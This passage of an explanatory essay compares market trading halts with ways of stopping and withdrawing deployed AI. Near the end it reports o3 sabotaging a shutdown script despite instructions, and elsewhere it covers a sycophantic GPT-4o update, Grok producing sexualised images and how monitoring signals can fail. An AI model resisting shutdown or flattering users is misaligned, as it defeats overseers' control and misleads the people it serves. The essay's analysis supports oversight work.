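The hardest part of review by exception is deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through imagined emergencies under proposed rules that would let pilots choose their own routes. In one, an aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, as rush-hour traffic approached its path.

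One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but the others thought this would overwhelm them. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would have flooded them with messages, and controlling only the nearest few could have made matters worse. A general warning was of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group finally wondered whether it had to act at all.

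Stepping in early was hard to justify because there was too little evidence of danger, but waiting for that evidence would have left too little time to use it. The study was small, and the participants worked from still pictures without a time limit. But the dilemma is close to the one at the LME, where the chief executive concluded at 5:50 a.m. that the nickel market was disorderly and trading continued until 8:15.

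Automatic halts fix the timing in advance, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Dekker and Woods expected people to swing from stepping in too late to stepping in too early after a narrow escape. The first US market-wide threshold has moved similarly. Exchanges raised it to 10 percent after the unnecessary halts of 1997 and lowered it to 7 percent after the 2010 crash, which had not triggered it. An early intervention also destroys the evidence of whether it was needed, and nobody can say whether the 2020 halts prevented anything worse.

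### Where people still decide

People make fewer decisions about single trades than they did in 2010, but they still make these:

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds and band widths | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Public filings and a comment period |
| Halting a stock because of company news | Staff of the listing exchange | General guidance |
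| Pausing a stock in a straddle state | The listing exchange | The plan permits a pause but does not require one |
| Halting a stock overnight | The listing exchange | A halted stock stays shut until the night session ends |
| Cancelling a daytime trade | An exchange officer | A short list of exceptions, mostly for faults and wrong reference prices |
| Suspending nickel and cancelling its trades | LME executives | A broad power, which the courts reviewed afterwards |

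Some of this discretion is mostly theoretical. A straddle state occurs every 5.6 seconds on average, so staff can hardly consider pausing the stock each time.

US companies must warn their exchange at least ten minutes before releasing important news during the trading day, and a team at the exchange decides whether to halt trading. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2017) examines these news halts on the NYSE and Nasdaq from 2012 to 2015. Half lasted less than seven minutes, but a few very long ones raised the average to about 100 minutes.

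The guidance treats good and bad news alike, yet the exchanges were more likely to halt a stock for bad news than for equally important good news. To see whether discretion was responsible, the researchers separated halts that followed a rapid price move, which rules largely dictate, from halts that came before one, where staff had more choice. The bias towards bad news appeared stronger in the second group, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

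The bias may be reasonable, because a price fall can force investors who have borrowed to sell, which pushes the price down further, and a rise seldom has an equally strong effect. The market-wide circuit breaker also responds only to falls. But according to Zechman's later summary, also titled *Why can't I trade?*, halts reflect the preferences of the parties that exchanges serve, as well as the official aim of limiting volatility. An exchange earns money from the companies it lists, so investors have some reason to want its choices written down in advance.

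#### Has discretion only moved?

Critics of automatic rules can say that the rules shift human discretion to whoever writes them rather than removing it. For cancellations this is largely true, and the shift is an improvement, because officials now set the thresholds before they know who will gain.

Rules written in advance go out of date, however, and cannot anticipate every failure. Staff therefore use discretion mostly in the hours without automatic pauses and when the reference price is wrong, which is also when they have the least information. Overnight, for example, they must decide whether a stock is stuck at its band because of news or because hardly anyone is trading.

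Keeping a person in charge is also no use if that person can't see what is happening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a test called tracing, which a system fails if the manager named as responsible neither understands it nor can change it. At the LME, different people had the knowledge and the authority. The staff watching nickel could not declare the market disorderly, and the executives who could were asleep.

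### Harms that never move a price

A halt can't stop a harm that doesn't move the price or moves it only slowly. Suppose a dealer fills a million shares a day for small investors at a price one cent a share worse than it should be. The investors lose $10,000 a day, or $2.5 million over 250 trading days. The price band for a large company's $25 stock is $1.25 away, 125 times the overcharge per share.

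Halts and cancellations miss slow mispricing in the same way. If false rumours push a $25 stock up by 1 percent a day for 30 trading days, it reaches $33.70 without coming near a price band. Someone who buys at that price and sells at $25 after the truth comes out loses about a quarter of their money. Knight's price-based safeguards had a similar gap because one of them let through any order priced less than 9.5 percent from the market.

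Regulators and firms rely on surveillance to catch such harms, searching trading records for suspicious patterns. Exchanges log orders and trades in detail, but surveillance can still be slow or incomplete. British police arrested Navinder Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, although his fake orders had been in the exchange's records from the start. In August 2022 the FCA fined Citigroup £12.6 million over "significant gaps" in its required arrangements for detecting market abuse.

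When surveillance does work, it usually leads to a fine or compensation. By then the trades have long since settled and can no longer be cancelled. Victims who never learn that they paid a cent too much may not ask for anything.

#### Would reviewing each trade catch them?

A person checking one trade at a time would miss most of these harms too. A one-cent overcharge looks normal until someone compares thousands of trades, and a single fake order looks like a real one until the trader has cancelled hundreds. Reviewers can also be wrong without knowing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding program felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

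Reviewing single actions works better than halts and cancellations when the reviewer knows something that the records don't contain. If a thief sells the shares in a stolen account at the market price, the sale won't breach a price band or give an exchange official a reason to cancel it, but the account's owner would know at once that it was unauthorised. Asking the owner to confirm a large sale or a transfer to a new bank account can prevent a loss that wouldn't trigger a halt. This is practical because an ordinary investor makes few such decisions.

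### Overseeing cases and overseeing systems

Legal research on automated decisions supports part of the argument for replacing review of single actions with halts and cancellations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines, some of which require a person to check the output of software that helps decide matters such as bail or welfare payments. He concluded that most research shows people can't do this checking reliably, and that requiring it does harm because it makes faulty software look safe and shifts the blame to the official who approved its output.

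Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any human checks on it work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

US market rules come fairly close to what Green proposes. Exchanges must publish and explain proposed changes, the SEC invites comments and decides, and many rules begin with a trial. But there are important differences. Public review depends on people taking part, and nobody commented on the overnight price bands. The SEC also made the market-wide circuit breaker permanent without proof of its main benefit, whereas Green wants evidence before adoption.

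Green's argument does not show that a system-wide stop is enough, because it concerns decisions that depend on individual circumstances, such as bail, and rules handle those badly. A share of a company is the same whoever sells it, so an exchange can apply one price band to everyone without being unfair to anyone in particular.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that watching a whole system and stepping in when needed works at a large scale but detects harm to individuals late. In share trading the delay is often tolerable, because most losses are money that someone can repay. In a welfare office, a family that wrongly loses its payments may go hungry long before the monthly totals look odd, and suspending the whole system would stop everyone else's payments too. Such an office needs a person who can review the family's case and restore the money quickly, even if its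 software can also be shut off reliably.

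## Stopping and withdrawing deployed AI

An AI system that trades shares must obey the same price bands and halts as any other trader. No comparable rule covers AI in general use. When a chatbot or AI agent goes wrong, the company that runs it usually decides alone whether to stop it and when to restart it. Since late 2024, financial authorities have been asking whether the existing halts suit AI traders, and some AI researchers want similar halts for AI outside finance.

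### AI traders that react alike

Computer programs already account for about 70 percent of US share trading, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024). The newer worry is about trading agents built on large language models, because a handful of companies supply the models and many firms would feed them the same news.

Suppose 100 funds each leave their selling to an AI agent, and each agent sells $10 million of shares on one day in ten. If the agents decide independently, about ten funds sell on a typical day, and more than 20 funds sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 agents use the same model and the same news, the funds sell $1 billion in total on one day in ten and nothing on the other nine.

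None of these agents malfunctions, so a firm testing its own agent would find nothing wrong. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, made this point in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The IMF expected AI to make trading strategies more varied in calm markets and more alike in bad ones, when many models might move into safe assets at once. Its evidence was thin, because three AI-run funds traded more of their holdings than usual in March 2020, but that doesn't show they traded in the same direction. The IMF advised regulators and exchanges to consider new thresholds for circuit breakers, and warned that badly designed ones could make prices swing more.

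In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named correlated trading as one of AI's main dangers. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), finalized in October, offers individual firms a voluntary "menu" of 12 practices, such as testing and human oversight, but a firm could adopt all of them and still sell at the same time as its rivals.

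The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in markets. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from it (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

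Few firms give agents much freedom so far. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, 80 percent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people made, 46 percent let agents act within set restrictions, 22 percent gave them conditional autonomy, and 2 percent gave them broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let agents trade freely is probably even smaller.

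The SEC has done less. Gary Gensler, its chair until January 2025, often warned that a crisis could start with many firms relying on the same few models. In June 2025, under his successor, the commission withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. That rule dealt with conflicts of interest, so it would have done little about firms relying on the same models.

#### What simulations show

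With so few agents trading freely, simulations are the main evidence on how a market full of them would behave. The IMF describes one by Fan, Pelger and Yu in which programs learn to trade by trial and error. One program knows more than the rest about the asset's true value and controls an eighth of the buying power, and the others split the remainder equally. The informed program was most likely to set off a self-reinforcing trend that became a price bubble when there were only two less-informed programs. When there were more, the price stayed closer to the true value. If the result carries over to real markets, the number of traders who decide independently is what matters, and 50 firms using one model might count as only a few.

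Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put language models into a simulated stock market with a working order book. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and bubbles formed, as they do in real markets. Similar instructions could therefore make agents trade alike even if different companies built their models.

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, which repeats classic laboratory experiments on herding but replaces the people with language models. The models relied more on their own information than people do and copied other traders less, though they did herd when told to maximise profit. But even agents that don't copy one another will sell together if they all interpret the same news in the same way.

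The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, started a more direct test in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the German central bank. The test, *Project Logos* (2026), compares portfolio managers run by language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions, to find out what makes their decisions converge.

#### Do the present halts suit them?

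Some members of a Bank of England advisory group thought that AI agents might act too fast to be stopped by circuit breakers or by kill switches, which shut a system down at once (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). This is a minor problem for US shares during the day, because software checks every trade against the price bands before it happens. It matters more where a person has to stop trading, as with single stocks overnight.

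A bigger problem is that buyers may not appear during a halt. A pause helps if traders with a different view use it to enter bids, as they did in the E-mini future in 2010. If most of the market runs on similar agents, they will see the same prices during the pause and will probably reach the same conclusion again. A halt would still break a chain of stop orders and give people time to step in, but fewer people may be ready to do so.

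Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that research should examine whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker, that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI caused a crash. She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does.

A switch that stopped only AI traders would resemble South Korea's sidecar, which suspends program orders in one direction. If AI agents supplied most of the bids, the switch would remove those bids while everyone else could still sell, as happened in 2010 when market makers paused their own trading.

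Li (2026), an independent researcher, suggested a more gradual approach in a comment letter to the SEC on overnight trading. Regulators would look for signs that unrelated systems were acting together, such as simultaneous withdrawals of bids, and compare them with normal levels. If the signs crossed published thresholds, a coordinating body could warn firms or restrict trading even if no single firm had broken a limit. The first steps would be smaller orders or tighter price limits, because cancelling everyone's orders at once could worsen a liquidity shortage. The proposal has no data behind it, and someone would still have to work out where to set the thresholds.

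### The flattering update of April 2025

Outside finance, the best-documented case of stopping deployed AI is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fuller one.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
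| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model's behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration is complete, after about 24 hours |

Users noticed the problem first and posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on giving up their medication. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so the update reached many of them in the three days before OpenAI began restoring the old version.

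Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests found no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It had no test for flattery. One cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited it.

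A circuit breaker based on user ratings would probably not have tripped, because people tend to like being flattered. The stop came because people read conversations and found them disturbing. OpenAI said afterwards that it would hold back a release over behaviour problems even if its metrics looked good.

Withdrawing the new version was easy because the previous one still existed and users had known the new one for only a few days. Restoring the previous version did not undo anything people had done on the new one's advice.

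### A withdrawal that users reversed

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some missed a tool they had built their work around, and others described losing a friend. Within a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

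In August, OpenAI was replacing a product rather than responding to a danger, so users had no safety reason to weigh against their loss. Even so, the episode shows that a company can remove a model in minutes and still be unable to keep it offline. Stopping a model probably gets harder the longer people have relied on it. GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year, while the April update had lasted less than a week.

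Safety entered the dispute in November 2025, when seven lawsuits in California blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Protests followed again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

### Two suspensions in 2026

In late December 2025 users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January X said that it had stopped Grok from putting real people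 into revealing clothing, though reporters could still get such images from the separate Grok app. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances.

The measures came one at a time, and each covered only part of the service. At 190 images a minute, each day of delay added more than 270,000 images. The company could see the images being made, but a rise in image requests also looks like commercial success.

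The second case involved agents belonging to many different owners. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that an unprotected database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Moltbook's operator took the site offline and issued new access keys. The security company Wiz counted 1.5 million exposed keys belonging to about 17,000 people.

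Taking the site offline cut off every account at once, much as a listing exchange's trading halt applies at every venue. But the agents ran on their owners' computers, so the operator could not stop anything they did outside the site.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treated the Flash Crash as an early example of automated systems destabilising one another, and suggested borrowing circuit breakers from markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considered a market in which agents buy services and computing power from one another. It proposed keeping that market partly separate from the human economy, so that a crash among agents would not spread to people, and included circuit breakers among the safeguards. In December 2025, several of the same researchers went further in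 *Distributional AGI Safety*, proposing automatic freezes on agents' activity when measures of the whole system cross preset limits.

These papers propose designs but do not test them. The designs are unrelated to the training method also called circuit breakers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained individual models so that the internal states that lead to a harmful answer are disrupted and the answer breaks off. This method interrupts one model's answer and doesn't halt a service.

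#### What would play the part of the price

If agents bid against one another for computing power, their market has prices, and a halt could work much as it does for shares. A chatbot's conversations have no price that reflects whether they do harm, so a breaker would need a substitute:

| Signal | What it could catch | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Answers that people dislike | Flattery can raise them |
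| Share of answers that a monitoring program flags | Harms that someone has already described | It changes when users ask about different things |
| Number of actions an agent takes per minute | Runaway loops like Knight Capital's | A busy day looks similar |
| Complaints and press reports | Harms that nobody thought to measure | They arrive late, and a campaign can inflate them |

The monitoring program is the most obvious candidate, but rare harms are hard to see in its totals. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the program flags 90 percent of harmful conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the number of harmful conversations doubles, the total rises by less than 1 percent, and an ordinary change in use, such as at the start of the school holidays, could change it by more.

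This kind of breaker could still catch a sudden, common failure, just as price bands catch a mistyped order. People would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to catch rarer harms.

#### Who would set the threshold

Exchanges propose the thresholds for halting share trading and the SEC approves them in public, whereas AI companies mostly set their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These thresholds mainly concern what a model is able to do, which a company tests before release, but a circuit breaker would have to react to how the deployed model is affecting its users.

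A company that sets its own breaker also loses revenue whenever the breaker trips, while its rivals gain customers. Exchanges had a similar problem with trading pauses in single stocks and solved it by adopting the same rule together. AI providers could do the same, but an outside body would have to check that they applied the rule, because only the provider sees the conversations.

#### Reaching several providers

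Many businesses use software that sends a request to another company's model if the first model doesn't answer. If one provider halted its model because agents were causing trouble, the agents' requests could move to a second provider within seconds, much as orders moved to other venues during the Flash Crash. To halt together, providers would need a shared signal and a way to recognise the same agent at each provider.

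Li's letter to the SEC describes a record that would help with stopping and withdrawing deployed AI. For each trading agent, a firm would record which system acted, who was responsible for it, what it was allowed to do, what information it acted on and how the firm could stop it. None of these details is specific to shares.

#### Models that anyone can download

The provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can stop new downloads from the original page but cannot stop people from using copies they already have. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already copied it and soon put it back online.

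This also limits what a provider can achieve by withdrawing a closed model with a dangerous ability. Breeden said that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that people can get round their safeguards. Withdrawal might then give several months to prepare, which can be valuable. After that, the only places left to apply a stop are the services an open model needs to do harm, such as banks, exchanges and hosting companies.

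### Legal duties to withdraw AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess borrowers or control safety equipment. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The three kinds of removal differ:

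- Withdrawal prevents further supply of the system.
- Disabling switches off a system that customers already have.
- A recall gets the system back from customers, or takes it out of service where it is.

The provider must also tell its distributors and customers, and inform the authorities if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Customers must stop using a system that they think poses such a risk. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. By comparison, OpenAI took one working day to restore the old version of GPT-4o.

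The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their makers substantially redesign them.

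A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 20 would not have required OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update. Another part of the Act covers the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

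In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered only copies under the developer's control. Developers also cannot recall, in the European sense, a model that others have downloaded.

### Easier or harder to stop than a market?

In some ways, AI services are much easier to stop than stock markets. A provider that runs its own model doesn't need an agreement among 17 exchanges. It can turn off one feature, or block one country or group of users, and leave the rest running. It doesn't have to find a price at which to restart, and it can often go back to an earlier version, which a stock market can't do. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it rolled back a GPT-4o update without needing anyone else's permission.

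That ease depends on having a good earlier version and few people who rely on the new one. It is much less clear that a provider could stop all its AI services. Stock exchanges close every weekend and rehearse their halts, so traders have plans for a closed market, but AI services have no regular closures. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group worried that a kill switch could shut off functions that a business or its customers can't do without. Businesses do get some practice at coping without AI when the cloud services that most of it runs on fail. The IMF cites a count of 205 hours of serious cloud disruption in 2023.

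A trading halt also leaves the market in a fairly safe state, since every trade has either happened or not. But a provider may stop an AI agent halfway through a task, after it has booked a flight and before it has paid for the hotel. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state", and what counts as safe depends on the task.

Unlike a share order in a trading halt, an AI agent might interfere with an attempt to stop it. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had instructed it to allow the shutdown. The experiment was artificial, and o3 could reach the script only because both were on the same computer. It could not have prevented OpenAI from cutting off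 its service.

Control of the switch therefore matters as much as its speed. Li's letter recommends that a trading agent should not be the only judge of its own condition, and that a separate system should enforce its limits. It also suggests that an alert should count as delivered only when a person acknowledges it, and that the agent should move to a safe state if nobody does so in time. Under that rule, the LME's unread alert on the night of the nickel squeeze would not have counted as delivered.
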